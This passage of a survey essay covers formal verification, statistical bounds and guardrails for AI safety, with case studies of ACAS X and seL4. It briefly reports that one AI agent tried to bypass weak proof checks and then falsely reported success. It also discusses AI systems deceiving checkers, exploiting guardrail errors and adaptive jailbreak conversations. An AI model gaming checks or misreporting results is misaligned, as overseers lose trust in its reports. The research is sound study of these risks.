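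A checker can catch this kind of mistake if a more detailed description already exists. In *NeuroAbs*, for example, Z3 compares each simplified part of the circuit with the original. Without such a comparison, even a translation between programming languages can go wrong unnoticed. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean in early 2026 and proved the result correct. The proof covers the Lean version for every possible input, but the evidence that this version matches the C code is that it passed the test suite.

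A physical environment has no original text to compare with. An AI can propose that the robot's wheels slip between 1% and 3% of the time, but only measurements can show whether the range is right. Automating this job therefore means automating experiments as well as writing.

### Writing the specification

Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that specifications are the main bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. His first example is the request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, leaving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, leaving 1, 3, 4. Either reading gives a precise specification, but only the user knows which is right.

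Experts also miss errors in specifications that look finished. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies this specification, which should also have required the result to include every shared element.

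An automatic test caught the mistake. It checks that the specification accepts the known correct answers to a set of examples and rejects altered versions of those answers. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3, but the faulty specification also accepts 2 alone.

Another approach is to ask the user about cases where plausible programs behave differently. In a study of 15 professional developers, such a tool raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. People could similarly review a robot's specification by looking at simulated runs near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. But they would see only a few runs, and a capable optimiser might find one they weren't shown.

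Mike Dodds, a verification researcher, is more pessimistic in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). He thinks that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive", but that most systems cannot have one. Nobody can say precisely what a web browser is supposed to do, for example. Compilers are an exception because they have a clear boundary, a clean mathematical description, and users who agree on what they should do. The same is true of cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels, which are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

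If Dodds is right, easier proofs will help a small group of systems a great deal and most others very little. But the hypothesis requires only limits on particular outcomes, not a full specification. Dodds cites a partial guarantee that works well: the Rust compiler rules out memory errors without any description of what the program is for. "The robot stays off the stairs" is a similar requirement. Dalrymple's sample specification, about harm to people who would have been fine had the AI done nothing, is much closer to the browser, because it requires an agreed definition of harm and a model of a world in which the AI did not act.

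### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero, so no proof of it would pass. An error that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement had mistakenly required one of the numbers to be below zero, no natural number would qualify, and a one-line proof would pass because there would be no cases to check. A specification that is true for this reason is called vacuous. For example, "Whenever its brakes fail, the robot stops within a metre" is vacuous in a model where brakes never fail.

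*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) discusses such failures in AI-written code and lists checks for missing or trivially true requirements. A specification can also omit a practical requirement. *P³* (2026) points out that two benchmarks set no limit on running time, so an agent can succeed with a correct program that would take longer to run than anyone could wait.

Sometimes the formal statement covers less than the text around it. Xena counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For the Poincaré result, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers also claim infinitely many. In *The Footprint Moved*, the site Artificial Wasteland describes an audit of its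 own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the proofs established.

The remedy is to read the formal statement, which can take a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The definitions needed to understand the Lean statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof went through, since a theorem with a wrong definition would probably be false. Safety specifications lack this protection, because a mistake in one often makes it weaker than intended and therefore easier to prove.

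A proof can also rest on an added axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small Lean files that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Some use an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's command for listing axioms reveals them. Others change a definition so that "2 + 2 = 5" is true under the new meaning of its symbols, and two independent checkers accept those files.

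An unjustified assumption is harder to notice in a proof about a robot than in a mathematical proof. In mathematics, any axiom beyond the standard few is suspicious, but a proof about a robot has to include many legitimate assumptions about things like batteries and floors.

AI systems will use such gaps if the checks are weak. Philipp's agent, for example, tried to bypass weak checks and then reported success. *TLAPS-Bench* added a strict mode to its proof tool that treats an omitted step as an error.

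### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel, the small program that everyone has to trust, failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part but accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

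Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Its author knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but someone who knows the bugs in both can still get a false proof past them.

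A better remedy is a checker with a proof of its own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. It checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. AI also helped produce a version in the programming language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm, to guard against faults in Lean's compiler.

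Con-leche comes close to the short chain of checkers verifying checkers that Dalrymple expected, with AI doing most of the work. But the official Lean kernel checks con-leche's proof, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Someone who doubts con-leche therefore has to trust the kernel, one of the programs con-leche was meant to back up, though a kernel bug would matter only if it affected this proof.

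Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to. That is reassuring about current agents, but Dalrymple's design has to withstand an AI that is trying to deceive the checker. The design also has to handle very large proofs, and de Moura says the current approach to independent checking does not scale to the biggest Lean projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

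### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a checker that it is right. The checker, *V*, may ask several rounds of questions. People write it by hand for one kind of problem and prove that it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince *V* of the correct answer.
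- Soundness: for every question *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover, however powerful, *V* accepts *y* with probability at most *s*.

A model *P* is β-self-proving for a distribution μ of questions if

Pr<sub>*x*∼μ, *y*∼*P*(*x*)</sub>[*V* accepts *y*] ≥ β.

Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s* on questions from μ. The soundness condition doesn't depend on μ, so it also protects a user who asks an unusual question.

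Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. A short proof is that 6 divides both numbers and equals 18 − 12, because any number that divides both must also divide their difference.

If *s* is 1%, any given wrong answer has at most a 1% chance of being accepted, but more than 1% of the accepted answers may be wrong. A model that is always wrong could have 1% of its answers accepted, and all of those would be wrong. Running the check three times with fresh randomness, and accepting an answer only if it passes each time, reduces the chance of accepting any given wrong answer to at most one in a million.

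The method needs a precise definition of a correct answer, so it doesn't solve the problem of specification. It could still help with very long proofs. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Giacobbe and colleagues note that checking temporal-logic properties of circuits is one of these problems. In principle, a fast checker could therefore verify the result for any circuit by questioning a prover, even where a written proof would probably be too long to read. However, the prover may need exponential time to answer.

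## Statistical and approximate bounds on large models

Nobody has proved a sound bound on how a frontier language model behaves over a long task. Researchers can still bound or estimate some properties of models that size if they accept a weaker guarantee, which may be false some of the time, cover only some inputs, or become accurate only in the long run.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers on a scale from V0 to V10.

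| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| V0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| V1 | Improvised tests |
| V2 | A standard set of tests |
| V3 | Tests that a program generates at random from a template |
| V4 | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| V5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| V6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
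| V7 | V6, with a search aimed at the likeliest failures |
| V8 | V7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| V9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| V10 | V9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

According to the paper, strong guarantees require V8, V9 or V10. The feasibility hypothesis requires V9 but not V10, because people can trust a proof they cannot read if they trust the small program that checks it.

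The guarantees in V6 and V7 are asymptotic, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as computing time grows without limit. Ordinary value iteration has the same kind of guarantee, yet it calculated almost no risk for a robot that crashed half the time. Unless we know how fast the estimate converges, we can't tell how wrong it is when the program stops.

In 2024, Dalrymple revised his ARIA thesis to allow "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" for methods that include adversarial training. The programme had previously sought sound bounds, and he widened its range to V7–V9 to include AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities in a world model. V7 falls short of the standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote. He kept sound bounds as a goal, but the change suggests that he did not want the programme to depend on them alone.

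### Counting failures

The simplest way to bound a failure rate is to run many independent trials and count the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops below 5% when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

At 95% confidence, a thousand clean trials give a bound of 0.3%. A bound of one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, or 95 years at one per second. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes far fewer extra trials, because the bound after *n* clean trials only rises from 3/*n* to 6.9/*n*.

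Statistical model checking applies this idea to simulated runs of a world model. The simulator doesn't list all the states, so state explosion is not an obstacle. The policy can be any size that the computer can run.

However, precise statistical estimates require many runs. For the cleaning robot in the worked example, the worst-case chance of a crash is 4.7% and the limit is 5%. A tester would need roughly 15,000 simulated runs to have an even chance of confirming the limit with 95% confidence, whereas the certificate confirmed it with two lines of arithmetic.

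Credal sets also complicate simulation. A simulator must draw each outcome from a single distribution, so someone would first have to find the worst distribution in the set, which is the problem that robust value iteration solves.

Retraining also weakens a statistical bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies whose failure rates are all just above the limit. If each test wrongly passes such a policy 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A sound checker passes none of them, however often the developer tries. If the developer counts the attempts and uses new samples for each, testing every policy at 99.75% confidence instead of 95% corrects for this and only doubles the bound, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which bounds the risk of harmful output from a language model with guardrails, includes a correction for trying several configurations.

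### Sampling bounds on language models

In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) of the University of Illinois use sampling to certify language models. They start from a knowledge graph, which links items such as drugs and diseases by their relations. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe with another. The prompt includes the text needed to answer. In a harder version, the program shuffles this text and adds distracting passages.

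There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the team asked each model 250 random questions per distribution and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative range for the true success rate that also works when the model gets some answers wrong. The table shows average 95% intervals for the chance of a correct answer.

| Model | General knowledge | With distractors | Medicine | With distractors |
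|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes. GPT-4o scored 88% on a fixed set of general-knowledge questions without distractors, but that result does not measure how much irrelevant text lowers its score. When two models' intervals do not overlap, the team can rank them with high confidence. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), a paper on the same approach, calls these rankings the first formal performance hierarchies among such models. *Lumos* (2025) lets people write the distributions as short programs and certify other properties the same way.

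In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model gives dangerous help at some point in a conversation. They took 68 scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime and generated 100 related questions for each. They then defined several random processes for choosing the questions in a conversation and sampled 50 conversations per scenario for each process. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives median 95% intervals.

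| Model | Chemical and biological, random questions | Cybercrime, random questions | Cybercrime, questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21.2–48.8% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
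| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Sampling is good at showing that a model is unsafe. Fifty conversations per scenario were enough to establish that DeepSeek-R1 typically failed more than 70% of the time on the random cybercrime questions. They are far too few to show that a model is very safe. The interval of 0–7.1% for Nova Premier is what any model gets when it fails in none of 50 conversations, so even a perfect model could not have done better. (The 3/*n* rule gives 6%. A two-sided interval is slightly wider.)

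Larger samples soon require a lot of computing time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) drew a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, not to all 50 together.

These intervals also depend on the judge. If GPT-4o overlooks some harmful replies, the true rate may lie above the upper limit. People could try to bound the judge's own error rate, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does with a PAC-Bayes bound. This bound is the judge's error on its training data plus an allowance for overfitting, which grows with the length of the judge's compressed description. In a simple version with 10,000 training examples, a description of 1,000 bits adds at most 19 percentage points, while one of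 a million bits pushes the bound above 100%, making it vacuous. Developers usually adapt a language model with a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adaptor, but every bound in the paper was vacuous for standard LoRA adaptors.

### A bound for one distribution of inputs

A sampled bound can change a lot with the distribution of conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4, the cybercrime interval was 2.8–20.5% with random questions and 19.5–46.7% when the questions adapted to the model's refusals. Both certificates can be correct because they cover different distributions. An attacker can choose conversations that neither sampling process is likely to generate.

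*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a limit on the error rate holds when the inputs change. A model answers only when its stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to someone else. The researchers set thresholds to keep the error rate below 20% on school science questions, then used them on questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded 20%, by 1 to 31 percentage points. The sampling distribution is itself a model of what users will ask, so this is another case of an inaccurate world model.

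Guarantees also weaken over long conversations, because multiplying the bounds for each turn gives a very loose bound for the whole, as it did for the route through nine rooms. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten this bound by grouping similar conversation states and tracking how the safety margin changes.

Some methods avoid part of the sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates a deterministic bound for each prompt from the probabilities that a language model gives to possible continuations. Suppose it has explored replies with a total probability of 93%, including 3% for replies that break a rule. The chance of a violation is then between 3% and 10%, because the unexplored 7% might or might not break the rule. More searching narrows this range, as in branch and bound. But a guarantee about prompts in general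 still requires sampling them. Using 300 prompts per task, *BEAVER* reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* goes further by giving bounds that hold for every prompt. It aims to stop, for example, a customer-support bot from answering questions on other subjects. The method compares the large model with a small one that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and is not given the user's prompt. In a simplified version, the system releases a reply only if the large model's probability for it is at most *c* times the small model's. The chance of releasing that reply is then at most *c* times the small model's probability for it, whatever the user types.

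This is a sound bound on a system that contains a large language model, and proving it doesn't require analysing that model. It is good evidence that developers can sometimes get a proof by adding a simple gate to a complex model. However, the bound is useful only for replies to which the small model assigns a very low probability. The gate can keep a bot on its subject, but the bound can't show that a reply on that subject is safe to act on.

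### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each input gets. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each model and tested the method on another 604 models with inputs of other lengths.

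The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. To find a shorter proof, the team studied how the models worked. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The model then copies the number it attends to, and the order of the inputs hardly matters.

A proof can therefore skip most combinations and check only inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number, and one other that might cause an error. A general argument then extends the result to all inputs, allowing for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out.

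| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation used | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified weight matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. It covers all inputs, whereas each proof in the verification competition covers only near-copies of one picture. Shortening the second proof by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by 25 points, because the explanation doesn't describe the models perfectly.

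Gross and colleagues identify small, unexplained errors as the main obstacle. Suppose a calculation contains 100 independent errors of at most 0.01. They usually cancel enough to leave a total of about 0.1 or less, but without information about their signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. In the paper's experiments, leaving out one technique for combining error terms lowered the bound from 70% to 35%, though the amount of arithmetic was about the same. A large network has many more places for such errors to build up.

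*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. That is a more modest use than certifying a frontier model. Gross and colleagues could run the brute-force proof only on inputs of up to four numbers.

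### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers may want to know about a failure that occurs once in a billion uses. Importance sampling is one way to estimate how often such rare failures occur, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful replies. The method samples from an altered model that gives harmful replies much more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original gives a certain reply once in a million times and the altered model once in ten, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. The paper tests the method only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering. An estimate from a finite sample can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply.

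The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wants to estimate how likely such failures are without observing one. It hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the network's weights and a description of its inputs, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably small. One of its researchers described this plan in a personal account.

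The researcher calls this kind of estimate "mechanistic", and admits that nobody has clearly defined the word. The rough idea is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup> could score +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers score +1, a sampler estimates the average score of all the numbers as 0.2. ARC's estimator starts by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. Under that assumption, the 100 results give no information about the other scores, so the estimator divides the total of 20 by 2<sup>30</sup> and estimates 0.00000002.

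ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks with that architecture. The most important result so far is ARC's algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. It estimates their average output on normally distributed random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, by computing each layer's mean, variance and similar statistics from those of the previous layer.

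When failures are rare, calculating their probability could take far less computation than sampling. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed contributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and a failure is an output above 6. The sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of failure is about one in a billion. Calculating this probability takes one line of arithmetic, while estimating it by sampling would take billions of runs.

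But if training has linked the contributions so that they always rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 10 and the chance of failure is 27%. Random networks are unlikely to contain such links, but trained networks are full of structure, so ARC needs a way to find that structure and pass it to the estimator as advice. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

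Deliberately hidden structure would be harder still. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. ARC proposes to address this by recording the network's structure as it forms during training. ARC has done little work on realistic inputs. It would accept sampling for these, reasoning that the data has not been optimised to fool people, whereas the model may have been.

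Even if all this worked, the output would be an estimate, and the true value could be higher. This matters because developers would train the model to make the estimate small, and training may find networks for which the estimate is wrong. ARC's plan therefore calls for an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure. A sound bound already withstands such pressure, at least relative to its world model.

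### Bounding harm with competing theories

Another proposal allows for errors in the world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests keeping many theories of how the world works and updating the probability of each as data come in. Before each action, a guardrail finds the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible and blocks the action if the chance of harm under that theory is too high.

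Suppose a robot is deciding whether to cross a rug.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| The rug is flat | 90% | 0.1% |
| The rug is slippery | 9% | 5% |
| The rug hides a hole | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 1.4%, which a robot that averages over the theories might accept. The guardrail instead ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps the flat-rug and slippery-rug theories and reports a bound of 5%. With α = 0.005, it also keeps the hole theory and reports a bound of 90%.

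The proof that this gives a valid bound uses a supermartingale, like the certificates for random environments:

1. Let the true theory have probability *P* before any data arrive. One divided by its current probability starts at 1/*P* and never rises on average.
2. Like the gambler's wealth, this quantity has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δ*P*.
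3. If α is less than δ*P*, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the total it compares against is at most 1.
4. The highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is then at least as high as the true one.

The bound holds at every time step, even if the data are not independent. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule is eventually safe. That rule uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so this guarantee is asymptotic.

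The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on a list that the system can in principle enumerate, and its starting probability must be above zero. Choosing α also requires knowing roughly how high that probability is. If the true theory starts at one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million. Any theory that predicts harm and has a probability above that level can then block an action. The theorem also assumes that the system calculates all these probabilities exactly, which is impractical for a rich set of theories.

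Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game explodes if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories, so although the theorem held, it gave little practical advantage in this game.

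A limit on the risk of each action can also mislead, because risks add up over many steps. A 10% limit per action allows a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 turns, and with that limit even a guardrail given the true theory often let the agent die.

This approach checks each decision as it is made, rather than checking the system before deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to check in advance, but that checking the safety of one answer is more likely to be tractable. They would use neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for the cautious theory. They list these networks' errors as an open problem, because the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them.

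## Deployed systems that carry proofs

Engineers have applied formal proof to deployed systems smaller than general-purpose AI models, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an operating-system kernel and the software of a military helicopter. No deployed general-purpose model has a proved bound on its behaviour.

### ACAS X, a policy computed from an MDP

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X instead uses a table of scores computed from an MDP.

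The airliner version describes an encounter by five variables: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The model treats the other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's reaction time as random. A collision carries a large penalty, and every piece of advice carries a small one, because needless alerts make pilots distrust the system. The designers divide the states into a grid and score each piece of advice in each state by working backwards from the moment of collision, using the Bellman equation with a maximum over the possible advice. In flight, the computer looks up these scores, averages them over the states the aircraft might be in, and picks the advice with the best average.

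The resulting policy does well on average in its own model, but that is no proof that any particular piece of advice is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the advice separately, as part of the system's development. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and worked in three steps:

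1. For each piece of advice, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision.
2. They proved the formulas correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.
3. They compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid.

The proof in the second step covers every future path in the model, so the third step needs only arithmetic at each point. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, the table gave advice that was not provably safe at about 15 billion points (2.3%) where safer advice was available. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice was provably safe, for example because the aircraft were already too close.

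In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. A second aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they pass about 22 seconds later, roughly 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after climbing another 155 feet, and the other aircraft passes only 67 feet below. The team traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the designers began to improve.

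Many of the 15 billion points are less serious because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) allows for one such correction, which leaves between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how the pilot reacts. The ACAS X team had independently found one of the faults exposed by the formal analysis in its own simulations.

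Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, but not a verification, because they checked only the grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect sensors, no turns, and another aircraft that never changes its vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that such severe restrictions on the other aircraft limit the guarantees' value in real encounters.

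Another team had applied probabilistic model checking to an MDP based on the ACAS X design. Jeannin and colleagues point out that this analysis inherits the MDP's errors, including those from dividing continuous motion into a grid, and that each new version of the table requires a new analysis.

ACAS X is the deployed system closest to what Dalrymple proposed. Its policy is a table, so checking it did not require analysing a neural network, but formal analysis still produced only a partial guarantee and a long list of faults. The designers had optimised the table for safety and convenience without considering how to prove things about it, so this result is some evidence for Dalrymple's view that developers should build policies to be checkable from the start.

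### Why aviation authorities accepted ACAS X

In Katz and colleagues' account, the evidence for ACAS X comes mainly from simulation and flight tests. The developers used nine months of US radar records to build statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, then simulated very large numbers of encounters. They also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, and pilots later used the system across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several tools for finding problems. Neural networks that compress a version of the ACAS X table became the ACAS Xu benchmark in the verification competition.

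The certification rules cover reliability and how manufacturers develop the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a missing or incorrect instruction to the pilot as a hazardous failure (Maggard, 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems*), so the software must meet Level B of DO-178C, the second strictest level of the standard for airborne software. The FAA tolerates a higher chance of failure than usual for that level because pilots also look out of the window for other aircraft and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

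The FAA allowed the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under its standard. A European Union (2025) regulation lets airliners carry ACAS Xa instead of the older system, TCAS, and FlightGlobal reported that the rule would take effect on 10 March. The International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.

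Regulators thus approved a policy computed from an MDP without a complete proof that it was safe. That was reasonable for a system that had decades of radar data and two independent safeguards. A new and very capable AI system would have neither, so the case for a proof would be stronger. But the example also shows that developers may have little commercial reason to pay for a proof when regulators accept good tests. This matters because the hypothesis requires decision-makers to find the switch worthwhile.

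Engineers in other industries are also deploying learned components ahead of the theory. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that such components already inform the actions of physical systems, although known problems with their consistency and explainability remain unsolved. It proposes research to close the gaps between machine learning and safety engineering. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps and leaves large language models to future work.

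### seL4, a proved operating-system kernel

Proofs about conventional software have gone much further. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code does only what a formal specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

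Trustworthy Systems reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One invariant is that if object A refers to object B, there is a way to get from B back to A. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof. The safe sets in closed-loop verification are invariants too. Finding invariants is the kind of work that AI agents now do, as in the verification of xv6.

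The team designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, the kernel mostly blocks interrupts while it is running, so the proof has to cover fewer possible sequences of events. The kernel lost little speed as a result. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 needs 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified competitor. The image classifiers trained for verifiability lost far more of their performance.

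| Component | Lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 10% slower at passing messages |
| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | its programs run 12% slower than those from a standard compiler |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 of code and proof | under 5 | 80% of an unverified equivalent |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

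The line counts for seL4 are higher than in 2009 because its developers extended the kernel and the proof. The 13 person-years cover the original kernel and its proof, but not the nine person-years spent on tools. All these components are small; most of Quark's code, for instance, is outside its verified core.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional error in the verified code. Over the same period, people found small defects in every unverified part that the proof depends on: the boot code and the assumptions about the compiler and the processor. For some processors, the project later removed the need to trust the compiler by verifying its output.

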